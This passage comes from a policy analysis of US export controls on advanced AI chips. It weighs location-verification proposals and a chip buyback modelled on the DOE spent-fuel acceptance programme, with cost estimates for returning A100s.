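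The rule exempts Chinese use for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable", so companies may challenge them. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

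BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS warned that it could impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The warning gives foreign governments a reason to look for smuggled chips, but it does not oblige them to send any back.

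### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act would make it easier to find out whether a chip has moved. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

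On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip export bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the defence bill's final text.

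The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip, but the department could also accept periodic audits at the customer's site. An earlier draft from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) was stricter, because every covered chip would have needed a mechanism for checking its location installed before export. That draft would also have required notifications from companies with export licences.

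Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the committee's wording does not require surprise inspections. A more serious limitation for recovering chips is that the requirement covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would apparently not need a mechanism as long as it stayed with the same owner.

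In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

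Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the Act. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China.

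Such a check can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be. If the chip does not reply, the exporter learns that something may be wrong, but not where the chip is. An owner can prevent a reply by disconnecting the chip.

Nvidia has started to require tracking without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can insist on this because these companies want to keep buying its chips. The requirement should therefore reach many legal owners sooner than the Act would, but buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to install the software.

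### Ways to recover chips already shipped

Getting a chip back would require a deal with its owner, and a legal owner would be the easiest to approach. The US government could buy the chip, or Nvidia could accept it as a trade-in for a newer one. Export controls would not force the owner to accept either offer, but an owner who needed a licence or more chips would have a reason to negotiate.

Leasing would give an exporter a firmer claim to its chips, because it would still own them and could write their return into the contract. The United States leased reactor uranium this way until 1964. Switching to leases now would not affect chips already sold. If a customer refused to return leased chips, the exporter would still have to enforce the contract in a foreign court.

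People holding smuggled chips would need a different offer. Anyone who came forward would risk exposing their supplier and losing access to future chips, so a registration scheme would probably have to promise not to punish them. It would also need a strict cut-off date so that smugglers couldn't buy more chips and register those too.

Governments could instead agree to gather chips at a few sites under international inspection. Owners could keep their chips, which would not have to return to the United States. China might accept this more readily than giving up its chips, but inspectors would need a reliable record of how many chips each country had. The highest estimate of smuggling is eight times the lowest, so a government could leave many of its chips out of the record without the others noticing.

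## What does the fuel programme teach an exporter that wants its AI chips back?

An exporter that wants its chips back would have to pay for them. Most of the fuel returned under the acceptance programme was waste, and operators in rich countries paid DOE to take it. A working chip earns money, so its owner will want at least what it is still worth. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was worth roughly $4,700 to $8,200 in late 2026. Some of the programme's rules would suit such an offer, but others would work badly because chips lose value over time and their owners can often buy more.

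### Waste and working assets

A reactor operator had reason to return spent fuel when

*F* + *S* < *D*

Here *F* is DOE's fee, *S* is the cost of preparing and shipping the fuel, and *D* is the cost of the operator's next-best option, such as reprocessing or new storage. DOE set *F* to compete with reprocessing. In poorer countries it charged no fee and paid for shipping, so an operator with spent fuel to dispose of gained from returning it if the alternative cost anything.

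The owner of a working chip has reason to return it only when

*P* − *S* > max(*E*, *R*)

*P* is the exporter's payment to the owner, and *S* is the cost of removing and shipping the chip. *E* is the present value of the chip's remaining earnings after running costs, *R* is its resale price, and "max" means the larger of the two. An exporter can charge a fee for taking back waste because the owner wants to be rid of it. Charging a fee for a working chip would make *P* negative, and no owner would accept that.

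A working chip is more like unused or still-useful HEU than like spent fuel. South Korea had returned its spent HEU by 2004 but had not agreed to return its unused HEU. In the parallel programme for Russian-origin fuel, a Russian official told GAO that Belarus had no intention of giving up its unused HEU. A site in Ukraine hoped to build a new reactor to run on its HEU.

Serbia did give up 48 kilograms of unused HEU in August 2002. In exchange, the Nuclear Threat Initiative contributed $5 million towards fixing safety and environmental problems at the site. The State Department spent about $2 million more on transport and on research into diluting the uranium. The total was about $146,000 a kilogram, while operators in rich countries were paying DOE to take their HEU.

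Jamaica, Mexico and Turkey received or waited for replacement fuel, a payment in kind. A State Department official suggested to GAO that DOE could also offer research grants to operators who agreed to close their reactors.

### What would 1,000 older chips cost?

Suppose an exporter offers to buy 1,000 A100s from data centres abroad. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the dealer Standard Mobile Company, put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 each in April. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reported a wider range, from $2,000 in a forum comment to about $7,800 for a refurbished card. The refurbished price presumably includes testing and a profit margin, so an owner would receive less. Private deals can also be much cheaper than advertised prices, according to Hashrate Index (2026). A resale value of $4,500 is therefore a fairly generous assumption.

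An owner who rents out A100s may value them more highly. According to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. Nearly all of that cost is for space in a data centre, and only about $0.05 is for power. The chip's yearly earnings are

8,760 × (*u* × *r* − *c*)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, *u* is the share of hours for which somebody rents the chip, *r* is the hourly rent and *c* is the hourly running cost. The table assumes that customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the share Zeoli uses for H100s, and that the owner pays the running cost even when it is idle. Rents fall by 18% a year, as A100 rents have since 2020. Later earnings are discounted at 15% a year to allow for risk and the cost of capital, which is another assumption.

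| Hourly rent today | Earnings in the first year | Value today of all future earnings | Years until the chip loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.02 | $2,750 | $4,100 | 3 |
| $1.30 | $4,470 | $8,000 | 5 |
| $1.58 | $6,180 | $12,200 | 6 |

A chip in use is usually worth more to its owner than its resale price because the owner already has the server, network and space it needs. A buyer of the bare card would have to provide these.

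If removal and freight cost $200 a chip, which is a guess, an owner with A100s in a storeroom should accept about $4,700 each, so the exporter would pay $4.7 million for 1,000. An owner who rents them out at $1.30 an hour would want about $8,200 each, or $8.2 million for 1,000. At the lowest rent, a chip would earn less than its resale price, so $4,700 would still be enough. At the highest rent, the owner would want $12,400 each.

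Some owners could not sell their chips even at a good price. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, has contracts for its A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Other owners have borrowed against their chips, typically with three- to five-year loans, and would presumably need the lender's consent to sell them.

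Buying back older chips saves the exporter little if its aim is to remove computing power. An A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so at $8,200 a chip the exporter pays about $26,000 per H100-equivalent. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 will earn about $12,000 a year for the next three years. With the same discounting and shipping cost, the exporter would pay about $27,600 for that H100.

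The exporter would also have to keep changing the price it offers. DOE kept its fee ceilings the same for almost 16 years, but H100 rents rose by 22% in the month to 7 September 2026, according to 정's Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Zeoli, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a similar rise of 40%. A published offer could therefore be too low within weeks. One solution would be to tie the price to a rental index.

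An offer would be much cheaper during a glut. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices can collapse, rather than fall gradually, when new supply arrives faster than buyers can absorb it. Late 2026 was a poor time to buy. Customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity listed on demand that September, up from 74% in March, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. At 90%, an A100 that rents for $1.30 an hour earns about $6,700 a year instead of $4,470.

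### When would owners give chips away?

An owner might give a chip away once its rent no longer covers its running costs and nobody will pay for it. In the worked example, the chip stops covering its costs when *r* falls below *c* ÷ *u*, about $0.57 an hour. The A100 would reach that point three to six years from now, when the design is about 9½ to 12½ years old.

Cloud companies have retired older chips slightly sooner. Google and Microsoft withdrew Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight, and Google withdrew the P100 after nine. Zeoli notes that none of these chips had stopped working. In one group of 448 A100s, the operators replaced only 0.36% a year.

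Ornn's figures suggest a longer life. Its price for a five-year A100 rental is 80% of its one-month price, and the design would be more than 11 years old when such a contract ended. But Ornn, which sells market data, describes these long-term prices as analysts' indications, so possibly no one has agreed to pay them.

How soon an owner will give up its chips depends as much on its spare space as on the chips' age. A company with an empty building might count electricity as its only cost and could profitably run A100s for many more years, while one that needs the space for newer chips might give them up early. The second company is more like a reactor operator with a full storage pool, which had to shut down if it kept its old fuel.

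Nvidia could also shorten a chip's useful life by ending software support. Eight years after launching the V100, it dropped that generation of chips from a new version of CUDA, the software for programming its chips. If it treats the A100 the same way, support would end in 2028. Owners could keep using older software, though newer AI models might not run on it.

### Which of the programme's rules would work for chips?

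DOE accepted fuel whose uranium had been enriched in the United States, whoever made the fuel. The equivalent would be to accept chips designed by American companies, whoever manufactured them. Origin is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. DOE discovered this with HEU, and in 2009 it agreed to accept some that other countries had supplied. An exporter trying to reduce computing power would do better to accept any chip above a performance threshold.

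Operators that held both HEU and LEU had to return the HEU first. The equivalent for chips is to take the fastest first. DOE could insist on its order because operators wanted to dispose of their LEU too. Chip owners have no such reason to comply, and they value their fastest chips most. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the newest chips had a median advertised rent of $5.45 an hour in November 2026, compared with $1.60 for the group that includes the A100 and H100. An exporter that refused an owner's older chips until it had received the newest ones would probably receive neither. It could instead pay more per unit of computing power for faster chips.

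DOE also required operators to promise to convert to LEU. An exporter could similarly require owners to promise not to use their remaining chips for military work or to train certain models. That promise would be much harder to check. A converted reactor contains different fuel, which inspectors can measure, but the same chip can run both hospital software and weapons simulations.

A change of hardware is easier to verify. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy paper from rebuilding.tech, proposes looser export rules for chips with built-in security features. An exporter could offer easier access to future chips to owners who replace their old ones with chips that report their location. This would probably appeal most to owners who were going to upgrade anyway. GAO found in July 2004 that 35 of the 66 research reactors still using HEU could have converted, but most of those 35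 had no plans to.

The programme did not accept fuel from reactors that started up after it began. A cut-off is even more important for chips, because the exporter is paying. Nobody could make money by buying reactor fuel to return it, but if the exporter offered $8,200 for an A100, a dealer could buy one for $4,500, spend $200 on shipping and make $3,500. The exporter should therefore accept only chips that the owner already had on the day it announced the offer, and ask for import papers or invoices as proof.

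DOE's division of countries by income would be of little use to a chip exporter. DOE meant it to identify operators who could afford to pay, but an A100 sells for much the same price wherever its owner lives. Chips also appear to have reached China through both Singapore, which is a high-income country, and Malaysia, which is not. The exporter could instead pay according to each chip's model and condition, or hold an auction and buy from the owners who ask for the least. It might also pay for shipping directly, which would help owners with only a few chips.

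Supplying replacement fuel brought back some HEU that free shipping had not. LEU fuel could keep a reactor running without being directly usable in a bomb, but a newer chip does everything the old one did, and faster. Swapping 1,000 A100s for 1,000 H100s would more than triple the owner's computing power, while swapping them for about 315 H100s would leave it unchanged. In that second case, the exporter would gain only if it could monitor the new chips better than the old ones, or if it gave the owner access to computing in a data centre that the exporter trusts instead of new chips.

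The programme's original timetable gave operators ten years to use their fuel and three more to ship it. An A100 could become almost worthless in that time, so an offer to take back chips should last for months. The price should fall on a published schedule. If the exporter kept its offer at $8,200 for a full year, owners would wait until the last day so they could collect rent as well as the payment. In the central case, the chip would be worth about $4,700 to its owner after one year, so the offer should fall to about $4,900 by then.

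Finally, DOE named the ports and storage sites that would receive the fuel. Choosing a site for returned chips is simple, since chips need no shielded casks or deep pools, and a warehouse is unlikely to draw a lawsuit like the one South Carolina filed over the fuel. But owners must be willing to send their chips there. Germany declined to return its Russian-origin HEU to Russia, partly because of doubts about Russian security, although officials at the site holding the HEU were willing to send it.

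An exporter could avoid that problem by having an inspector destroy the chips near the owner's data centre. DOE considered something similar for Russian-origin fuel. It would have brought "mobile melt-and-dilute" equipment to a reactor and turned the spent HEU into blocks of LEU, so that shipping delays would matter less.

### What would a voluntary offer miss?

The owners of most concern have the least reason to accept a voluntary offer. Iran and Pakistan could have returned their HEU free of charge, but American diplomats could not persuade them. A Chinese military laboratory with smuggled H100s would be even harder to persuade. It could not legally buy replacements, so the chips would be worth more to it than the market price, and accepting the offer might expose its supplier. The offer would mostly attract owners with old chips in storage. Raising the price would bring in more ordinary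 owners long before it persuaded the laboratory to sell.

The exporter could still report an impressive number of returns while most of the computing power stays abroad. DOE expected that by 2029 it would have received 55% of the planned fuel elements, but only 36% of the uranium. Suppose a country has 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s, and the owners return every A100. They have returned half the chips, but only about 24% of the computing power. An exporter should therefore report returns in H100-equivalents.

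Even H100-equivalents can mislead, because they measure only raw speed. Ornn compared the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable language model, on different chips. At full use, a million tokens (fragments of words) cost $0.12 on the older A100 and $0.27 on an H100. The two results came from different software set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but returning an old chip may remove more capacity to run models than its H100-equivalent figure indicates.

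Extending a deadline can also make the next one less convincing. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials wanted a ten-year limit so that the United States would not become everyone's "garbage can". DOE extended the deadline in 2004, and five years later some operators were postponing shipments to delay the cost. After the second deadline passed in 2019, Galan and Jackson wrote that their office was still committed to helping operators with eligible HEU.

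However, the evidence that extensions weakened the programme's deadlines is mixed. Returns sped up again before May 2019, so operators evidently took that date seriously despite the earlier extension. They may have had little choice, because many had only LEU left and the new exemptions favoured HEU. A chip owner who expects an extension has a stronger reason to wait than a reactor operator did, because the chip earns rent in the meantime. If the price the exporter offered kept falling, waiting would be costly even if the exporter later extended the offer.

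An exporter also has no special claim to chips that its rivals designed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. An offer limited to American designs would not cover these chips. The exporter could offer to buy Huawei chips as well, but Huawei could use the money to make more. This was less of a problem with HEU, because few countries could enrich uranium and the United States could ask other suppliers to restrict their exports.

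### Could an owner return a fake, or simply buy another chip?

An exporter that pays for returned chips must check that each one is genuine, eligible and working, because an owner could profit by handing in a broken chip or a cheaper one with a false label. Reactor operators had little to gain by sending DOE the wrong fuel, since those in rich countries paid DOE for every kilogram it took.

Serial numbers would help identify returned chips if Nvidia and its server makers shared their sales records, though those records might show only the first buyer and not later sales. With the H100, Nvidia introduced a secret key, built into each chip at the factory, that software can use to confirm the chip is genuine. For A100s, inspectors would probably have to check the serial number against the sales records and run a performance test. They should do this before destroying any chips, so that auditors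 do not reject the results, as GAO rejected NNSA's claim for HEU diluted in Britain.

The more serious problem is that an owner could sell the exporter an A100 and use the money to buy another. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used A100s and H100s (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). An owner who can buy there might accept little more than $4,700 for a chip that would earn $8,000, because a substitute costs only $4,500. The exporter would get a good price but would not reduce that owner's computing power.

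The number of A100s in the world would still fall by one. That could raise prices slightly and leave some other buyer without a chip, but not necessarily a buyer the exporter is worried about.

The United States had limited the replacement of returned reactor fuel by requiring a promise to convert the reactor, both for new HEU exports and for returns. An exporter of chips would also need to control new sales to any owner who returned chips. But those controls would make the owner's existing chips harder to replace, so the owner would want the full $8,200 or more for them. Strict controls would therefore make the offer expensive, though it would achieve little without them.

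### Is the precedent worth using?

The precedent is most useful for chips that are about to leave service in friendly countries. Their owners already want to sell, and without an offer from the exporter, the chips would go to dealers who might pass them on to smugglers. The acceptance programme similarly worked best when operators had finished with their fuel and their governments supported its return. It also showed that a government could deal with owners in more than 30 countries under one set of published rules, though it had no legal claim to most of the fuel.

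The exporter could also recover much of its money if it doesn't destroy the returned chips. DOE had to store the fuel it received, but an exporter could resell chips to buyers it trusts or use them at home. If it bought an A100 for $4,700 and resold it for between $2,800 and $4,500, the net cost would be $200 to $1,900, before testing and storage.

Even so, it would need a lot of money at the start. Standard Mobile Company, a dealer with reason to make its market sound large, estimates that AI upgrades displaced $4.2 billion worth of chips in 2025 and 2026. That is about 36 times what DOE spent on the acceptance programme in its first eight years, without adjusting for inflation. The exporter could begin with a smaller group of sellers, and future sales contracts could give it the first chance to buy chips back.

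The first argument against the precedent is that AI chips lose their strategic value much faster than HEU does. HEU stays usable in weapons for far longer than any government could hope to guard it, so removing it from a reactor in 2026 is still worthwhile, 30 years after the programme began. An A100 falls further behind newer chips each year, even if nobody collects it. If an exporter waits until the chips are cheap to buy back, it will collect them when they matter least. To get them back sooner, it must pay their owners most of what the chips would have earned.

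Buying back even a small share of the chips would also be expensive. One per cent of the computing power available to China is about 28,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $730 million at $26,000 each. The owners might not sell at all. DOE's customers often wanted to get rid of their fuel, yet it still expected to receive little more than a third of the uranium it had planned for. The same money might do more if spent on finding smugglers or checking where new chips go.

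These objections are decisive for chips held by smugglers, armed forces or anyone else who needs them and cannot easily buy more. They are weaker for retired chips, because their owners will sell them for little and the exporter can resell them. Whether buying them improves security depends on how many would otherwise have reached the wrong buyers, and existing smuggling estimates do not separate used chips from new ones.
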